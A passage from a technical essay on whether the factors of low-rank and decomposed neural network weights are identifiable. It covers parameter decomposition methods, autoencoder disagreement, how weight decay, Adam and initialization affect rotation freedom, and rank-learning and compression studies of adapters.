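Researchers tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Usually only one input is active at a time. The network's first matrix has rank two, but SPD split it into five terms, one per input, because the network then usually needs only one term at a time.

A variant of this network has a 2 × 2 identity matrix in the middle, through which all five features pass. SPD split this matrix into two rank-one terms that were active on the same inputs. Only their sum is meaningful, because if two terms are always needed together and read nothing from other inputs, any other two rank-one terms with the same sum meet the objective equally well. The usual GL(2) freedom therefore remains within the pair. Grouping terms that are active together recovers their sum but not a unique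 split.

SPD can also merge terms that should stay separate. The terms uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ sum to u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which also has rank one. If the two terms are needed on different inputs, each input needs one term whether or not they are merged, so the importance penalty does not discourage merging. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which introduces VPD, gives an extreme example in which eight terms could replace 64 separate circuits.

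VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs on which a term is needed. If two terms are each fully needed on 100 inputs, their penalties add up to 2 × 100 × log₂101 ≈ 1,332. The merged term is needed on 200 inputs and has a penalty of 200 × log₂201 ≈ 1,530. Some VPD terms still seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of v·x. The penalty also does not discourage mixing terms that are always needed together, because mixing them does not change how often they are needed.

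### Results on a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method had 38,912 rank-one terms available for the model's 24 attention and feedforward matrices. It used about 10,000 of them, and a single token needed 205 on average.

The decomposition is only approximate. Keeping only the terms with an importance above zero raises the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. The decomposed model also withstands only a weak search for damaging removals. Its KL divergence from the original model (a measure of how much their predicted probabilities differ) was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 25.3 after 160. The paper argues that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but the case against spurious terms relies on the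 network tolerating any combination of removals, which it only partly does here.

Varying the number of available terms gave a clearer result. VPD kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 terms (by a slightly different count) as the number available ranged from half to four times the original. Transcoders, which imitate feedforward layers using sparse features, used more features roughly in proportion to the number available, and further analysis showed that they were splitting existing features rather than finding new ones. VPD's stable count is evidence against this kind of splitting, although two decompositions with the same number of terms can still contain different terms.

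Removing one query term in the second layer greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads, while removing other query terms had little effect. The paper measures the size of each query term within each head, but that size depends on the gauge unless it is zero.

### Sparse autoencoders that disagree

Sparse autoencoders make a similar assumption about activations, with a dictionary of learned features in place of the weight terms. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained them on the same data from different random starts and found that they learned different features. A sparsity penalty was therefore not enough to make the features unique in practice. It is unclear from this result whether the objective has many equally good solutions or one best solution that training usually misses.

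Even a single best solution could be misleading. Suppose a model has two features, u₁ and u₂. Each occurs alone in 10% of texts, and they occur together with equal strength in the other 80%. A dictionary containing u₁ and u₂ uses an average of 1.8 features per text. Adding u₁ + u₂ as a third entry reduces this to one feature for every text. The sparsest dictionary depends on how many entries we allow and how often the features occur together.

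In bilinear autoencoders, differences in individual features can be separated from differences in the overall reconstruction. The quadratic features, called latents, reconstruct all the products xⱼxₖ of the entries of an activation vector x. The rows of a matrix M contain the latents' coefficients, and the reconstruction depends only on MᵀM. Replacing M with RM, for any rotation R, therefore mixes the latents but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Only a sparsity penalty or a restriction on the form of the latents can rule out such mixtures.

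*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* compares the reconstruction maps of autoencoders trained from different random starts and finds them over 99% similar. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* also compares individual latents, matching them one-to-one with a method based on Paulo and Belrose's. Between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, although the overall similarity was above 90% when the penalties were close. Latents that combine several squares varied the most.

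These autoencoders had different objectives, so we would expect some disagreement between their latents even if each objective had a unique solution. Comparing latents across random starts with a fixed penalty would test uniqueness more directly.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* responds to the debate by suggesting that researchers ask which decomposition is most interpretable instead of which is true. That is reasonable for exploring a model, but a researcher who chooses a decomposition for its interpretability can't then cite that interpretability as evidence that the model computes with those particular features.

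## What training does to the freedom

Many sets of factors give a layer the same function, and training always ends at one of them. If training tended towards particular axes, a researcher could read the stored factors without adding a convention or an assumption. Whether it does depends on the initialization, the penalties in the loss and the optimizer's update rule.

### A difference that stays constant

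Suppose that a loss depends on B and A only through W = BA, and let Z again be the matrix of its derivatives with respect to W. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the factors at the rates

dB/dt = −ZAᵀ and dA/dt = −BᵀZ.

By the product rule, BᵀB and AAᵀ change at the same rate:

d(BᵀB)/dt = −AZᵀB − BᵀZAᵀ = d(AAᵀ)/dt.

The difference BᵀB − AAᵀ therefore keeps its initial value throughout training, whatever the data. With a finite step size η, each step changes the difference only by an amount proportional to η².

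So factors that start balanced stay balanced. Query and key matrices usually start with entries from the same distribution, which may help explain why Kim found the heads of public checkpoints close to balance. An adapter instead starts with B = 0 and a random A = A₀, so BᵀB = AAᵀ − A₀A₀ᵀ at every later time. The sum of the squared entries of A therefore always exceeds that of B by the same amount.

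Weight decay gradually removes this gap. It adds the penalty (λ/2)(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²) to the loss, where ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared entries of B. This adds −λB to the rate of change of B and −λA to that of A, so the difference BᵀB − AAᵀ shrinks by the factor e^(−2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, t is 1 and the difference shrinks by only 2%.

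### Weight decay and the nuclear norm

At a minimum of the penalized loss, B and A must have the smallest sum of squares of any factors with the same product, since otherwise we could lower the penalty without changing the function. To find that smallest sum, let W = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition. The singular values add up to

tr(Σ) = tr(UᵀB · AV) ≤ ‖UᵀB‖ ‖AV‖ ≤ ‖B‖ ‖A‖ ≤ ½(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²).

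Every inequality holds with equality for the factors UΣ^½ and Σ^½Vᵀ, so half the smallest sum of squares equals the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values. For W = diag(2, 1), the nuclear norm is 3.

Rotating these factors to UΣ^½R and RᵀΣ^½Vᵀ preserves both Frobenius norms, so the rotated factors also minimize the penalty. Weight decay therefore removes the scalings but leaves all of O(r). It also changes the function the layer learns, because penalizing the sum of the singular values pushes small ones to zero and can lower the rank of W.

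The same penalty, weight decay, removes more of the freedom when the factors have no internal index. *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber et al., 2025) replaces each weight w with a product of D numbers. At any minimum with weight decay, these numbers have equal absolute values, and the penalty becomes a sum of terms |w|^(2/D), which drives many weights to zero. No rotation can mix the factors of different weights, so only the signs of the factors stay free.

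### When all rotations are equally likely

Weight decay does not choose between rotations, but the start or the optimizer might. Consider a training procedure with two properties:

1. The initial factors (B, A) are exactly as likely as (BR, RᵀA), for every rotation R.
2. Each training step respects rotations. If it takes (B, A) to (B₁, A₁), it takes (BR, RᵀA) to (B₁R, RᵀA₁).

Applying the second property at every step shows that training is also exactly as likely to produce any rotated version of the factors as the factors themselves, so it does not favor any particular axes.

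Gradient descent has the second property, because replacing A by RᵀA turns the gradient ZAᵀ into ZAᵀR. Momentum and weight decay preserve it, as does Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes each gradient matrix before taking a step. The usual initialization of a low-rank adapter (LoRA) has the first property, because B is zero and the entries of A are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, which looks the same in every direction. Some software draws them from a uniform distribution instead, so the property holds only approximately.

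Suppose the third coordinate of an adapter trained this way responds to recipes. For every rotation, an equally likely random start would have led training to the same function with the response to recipes spread over several coordinates, so the label "cooking" fits the third coordinate only because of where training happened to start.

If weight decay has balanced the factors, the stored axes are a uniformly random rotation of any axes that the function determines. In a space with 16 dimensions, a given direction then typically has a cosine of about 0.25 with any one stored axis and about 0.5 with the closest of the 16. A stored axis with a cosine of 0.5 to a known feature is therefore no better a match than we would expect by chance.

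### Adam breaks the symmetry

Most adapters are trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides the running average of each entry's gradient by that gradient's typical size. Because it does this separately for every entry, it lacks the second property.

Adam's first step moves every entry by the learning rate η against the sign of its gradient. If one row of the gradient for B is (3, 1), that row of B changes by −η(1, 1). If we first rotate the factors by 45 degrees, the row's gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41) and Adam changes the row by −η(1, −1), which is −η(1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The original and rotated layers compute the same function before the step but generally compute different functions after it.

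Adam's updates depend on the stored axes, but this does not necessarily make those axes easier to interpret. If an adapter starts with B = 0, the first step sets nearly every entry of B to η or −η, so the coordinates are all equally large and none is sparse. Adam also treats reordered or sign-flipped coordinates alike, so even if it favours certain directions, it does not favour any particular order or sign for them.

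Nguyen and Tong (2026), in *SaMA*, argue that free rotations hinder Adam because they mix coordinates that Adam treats as independent. To test this, they trained an ordinary adapter and their own adapter for 400 steps on a small matrix-approximation task. They then changed each adapter's factors without changing the product and compared Adam's accumulated momentum with the new gradient. The cosine similarity was 0.25 for the ordinary adapter and 0.78 for theirs.

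However, they reordered the coordinates of the ordinary adapter and only rescaled those of the other. Reordering the factors but not the momentum pairs each momentum entry with the wrong weight, so a low cosine is expected and has nothing to do with rotations. One could test whether Adam favors particular rotations by starting several runs from rotated copies of the same factors and comparing where they end, or by applying the random-rotation test for sparsity described earlier to adapters trained with Adam.

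### Linear autoencoders as a solved case

A linear autoencoder is a factorized layer whose loss-minimizing factors are known exactly. It learns to reproduce its input x as BAx, where the encoder A compresses m numbers to k and the decoder B expands them back to m. Without a penalty, the best BA projects the data onto the subspace spanned by the k leading principal components, but A and B are determined only up to a transformation in GL(k). All k nonzero singular values of this projection are 1, so the singular value decomposition of BA does not identify the individual components either.

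Plaut (2018) reported, with a theorem, that the left singular vectors of a trained linear autoencoder's decoder are the principal components. This should have been impossible without weight decay, which the theorem left out. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) started from this result in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* and found that Plaut's code used weight decay. The theorem was later retracted.

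With a penalty of λ(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), they prove that A = Bᵀ wherever the gradient is zero. If λ is smaller than the k-th largest squared singular value of the data, the best decoders are

B = U(I − λΣ⁻²)^½Oᵀ,

where the columns of U are the k leading principal components, Σ contains the corresponding singular values of the data, and O is any k by k rotation or reflection. The penalty shrinks weaker components more than stronger ones. The singular values of B therefore differ, and its singular vectors are the principal components. The columns of B are still arbitrary mixtures of them because O is free.

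In an experiment on handwritten digits with k = 9, only the decoder trained with this penalty had singular vectors that matched the principal components. A penalty on the product BA did not have this effect, because it leaves all of GL(k) free. The experiment used Adam, but the theorem describes the minima of the loss, so it holds for any optimizer that reaches one.

### Unequal penalties, and a slow rotation

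*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) makes each column meaningful by giving each coordinate its own penalty, with λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λₖ. If λₖ is smaller than the k-th largest variance, the columns at every minimum are the principal components in order, and only their signs are free.

Two coordinates are enough to see why. Suppose that the columns of B are perpendicular with squared lengths p₁ > p₂, and that A = Bᵀ. Rotating the coordinates by θ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but raises the penalty by

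2(λ₂ − λ₁)(p₁ − p₂) sin²θ.

The cheapest arrangement puts the longest column under the smallest penalty and does not mix the two.

The same formula shows how weak this preference is. With variances of 4 and 2 and penalties of 0.1 and 0.2, p₁ is 0.975 and p₂ is 0.9. Rotating by 90 degrees, which puts both components in the wrong place, raises the objective by 0.015. Losing the second component would raise it by 1.62, about a hundred times as much. So gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but takes a long time to find the right axes within it, and it is hard to tell from the reconstruction error that this second stage is still going on.

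Bao and colleagues measure the difficulty by the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature at the minimum, to which the number of steps is roughly proportional. Even with the best choice of penalties, their lower bound on this ratio is

2(k − 1)(σ₁² − σₖ²) Σᵢ(σᵢ² − σₖ²) / (σ₁²σₖ²),

where σᵢ² is the variance of component i and the sum runs from i = 2 to k − 1. For ten components with variances 10, 9, …, 1, the bound is 583. For twenty with variances 20, 19, …, 1, it is 6,173.

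Nested dropout, an older method, deletes all coordinates after a randomly chosen one, so the first coordinate must be useful alone, the first two must be useful together, and so on. It has the same solution, and Bao and colleagues show that a deterministic version converges slowly too. In their experiments, adding an explicit rotation to each gradient step reaches the correct axes much faster.

A training objective can give every coordinate a fixed identity, but training may stop before it has fully done so. Even when training finishes, each coordinate is identified only as a principal component. Principal components are perpendicular, so the columns cannot match causes whose directions are not.

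### Noise that marks the rank coordinates

*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to adapters. The method adds random noise to B and A during training and learns how much noise each rank coordinate can tolerate. All entries in column i of B and row i of A, which make up coordinate i, share one ratio αᵢ of noise variance to squared weight. A penalty that shrinks as the noise grows pushes αᵢ up until the coordinate is useless, unless fitting the data requires the coordinate to be precise. At the end, the method removes coordinates with a large αᵢ.

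Their theorem covers simpler noise, with one variance dᵢ for the whole of coordinate i. Let D be the diagonal matrix of these variances. Replacing B by BR and A by R⁻¹A turns the noise covariances into RᵀDR and R⁻¹DR⁻ᵀ. If both must equal the same diagonal matrix, then MDM = D, where M = RRᵀ. As in the proof for balanced factors, this equation gives M = I. So R is a rotation, and since RᵀDR is diagonal, R can mix only coordinates with equal variances. If all the variances differ, only the signs and order of the coordinates remain free.

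Doyle and colleagues use noise proportional to the weights, and they note that each coordinate can then still be rescaled. We can check that coordinates cannot be mixed. Mixing makes each new row of A a combination of old noisy rows. For generic weights, two new rows that share an old one have correlated noise in at least one column, but the method allows only independent noise. The remaining freedom is therefore scale, sign and order, as in a CP layer.

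The experiments give weaker evidence that the selected coordinates are meaningful. When Doyle and colleagues added up the rank coordinates of trained adapters from least to most noisy, the sum approached the full update much faster than it did in random order. But sorting an ordinary adapter's coordinates by size would probably beat a random order too. The result shows that αᵢ reflects how much a coordinate contributes, but it doesn't show that another run would find the same coordinates.

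They also report that the method keeps about 63% of the coordinates on a grammar task whether it starts with 8 (keeping 5) or 16 (keeping 10), and they take this as a sign of structure in the task. But if the task needed a fixed number of directions, the method would keep about 5 in both cases.

### Penalizing or ignoring the freedom

In a ReLU network, a hidden unit's weights can be rescaled but not rotated, so penalizing the imbalance between the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weights is enough to remove the continuous freedom. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, uses the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths, averaged over all units. Under gradient flow, this penalty makes the imbalance decay exponentially unless training on the task keeps reintroducing it.

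Terin tested the penalty on a curve-fitting network with 20 hidden units. A weak penalty hardly changed the validation error (0.516 compared with 0.517), but one ten times as strong raised it to 0.63. At a learning rate of 0.02, the penalty stabilized training, but the error was higher than in unpenalized runs at lower learning rates. In a two-matrix product, the same penalty would fix only r of the r² free dimensions.

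Another approach is to use an optimizer whose effect on the product BA doesn't depend on the choice of factors. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) lists gauge-invariant optimization among the main ways to improve adapter training. One such update multiplies the gradient for B on the right by (AAᵀ)⁻¹ and the gradient for A on the left by (BᵀB)⁻¹. If we replace B by BG and A by G⁻¹A, the step for B is multiplied on the right by G and the step for A on the left by G⁻¹, so the product after the step is the same.

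With single numbers, we can store w = 6 as 2 × 3 or as 6 × 1. If the derivative of the loss with respect to w is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step of ordinary gradient descent lowers w to 5.87 in the first case and to 5.63 in the second. The corrected update gives 5.98 in both cases.

Such an optimizer makes the learned function independent of the starting gauge, but it does not make the factors easier to read. It has the second property from the symmetry argument for every invertible matrix, not only for rotations, so any G in the initial factors stays there until the end. (At B = 0 the inverse of BᵀB does not exist. Adding a small multiple of the identity fixes this, and the update then respects only rotations.)

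### Adapters that can only be rescaled

The structure of SaMA, Nguyen and Tong's adapter, removes the rotations. SaMA multiplies two block-diagonal matrices with a fixed reordering of the coordinates between them. With its rows suitably ordered, the update is a grid of blocks, each the outer product of its own column vector and row vector. Nguyen and Tong prove that the only remaining freedom is to rescale each coordinate. The grid shows why, since a nonzero rank-one block determines its two vectors up to scale.

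For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, SaMA with a 16 by 16 grid stores 131,072 numbers and has 256 flat directions, the same as an ordinary adapter of rank 16. SaMA's flat directions rescale 256 separate coordinates, while the ordinary adapter's mix 16 coordinates.

A researcher could read each block's vectors directly, but the division into blocks comes from the numbering of the inputs and outputs. Renumbering the neurons changes this division, just as it changes the spectrum across a cut in a tensor train.

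On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B reached 67.7% with SaMA and 62.9% with an ordinary adapter that had four times as many parameters. This comparison does not isolate the effect of SaMA's smaller gauge freedom, because the SaMA update had rank 64 and the ordinary update had rank 32. Nguyen and Tong therefore trained a version of SaMA with extra freedom, in which dense 16 by 16 matrices could mix the coordinates. They report that this version did noticeably worse on two mathematics benchmarks.

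That is the most direct evidence here that free mixing hurts training with Adam. But rewriting the factors also changes the size of Adam's steps in the full weight, which could account for part of the loss.

### Compressing a trained adapter

If training had left an adapter in poorly chosen coordinates, changing them might make its file smaller. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, searched for factors with the same product that compress to a smaller size with Zstandard, a standard compression program. For a public rank-8 adapter of the language model Qwen3, the compressed file was 4,287,504 bytes.

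| Change of factors | Bytes saved |
|---|---|
| Rotations only | 64 |
| Rebalancing | 838 |
| General invertible 8 by 8 matrices | 845 |
| Rotations combined with rescaling | 857 |

The best result is a 0.02% reduction in file size, and nearly all of that comes from rebalancing. To check that the method could detect a bad basis, Koike-Akino scrambled a synthetic series of rank-4 adapters. Undoing the scrambling reduced the series from 6,162 to 2,744 bytes.

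The test rules out a large and easily found saving, but it does not show whether the stored axes are special. The search would find nothing better if they were the best possible axes, or if they were random and no choice of axes produced repeated values. Zstandard compresses exact zeros and repeated bytes much better than entries that are merely small, so the search could also miss a basis that a researcher would call sparse. The search was also incomplete, because the search over general invertible matrices saved 12 bytes less than the search over rotations combined with rescalings, even though every such combination is itself a general invertible matrix. Compressing randomly rotated copies would be more informative, since a clear increase in size would mean that the stored axes are unusual.

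Koike-Akino also compressed five successive checkpoints of another rank-8 adapter together, storing mostly the differences between them. Changing the basis of the later checkpoints saved only 97 of 60,567,188 bytes, so the coordinates had hardly drifted during training. We would expect this under gradient flow, because the loss is constant along an orbit and its gradient therefore has no component in that direction. A researcher can therefore follow one rank coordinate through a training run, but a run with a different random A₀ may have entirely different coordinates that are just as stable.
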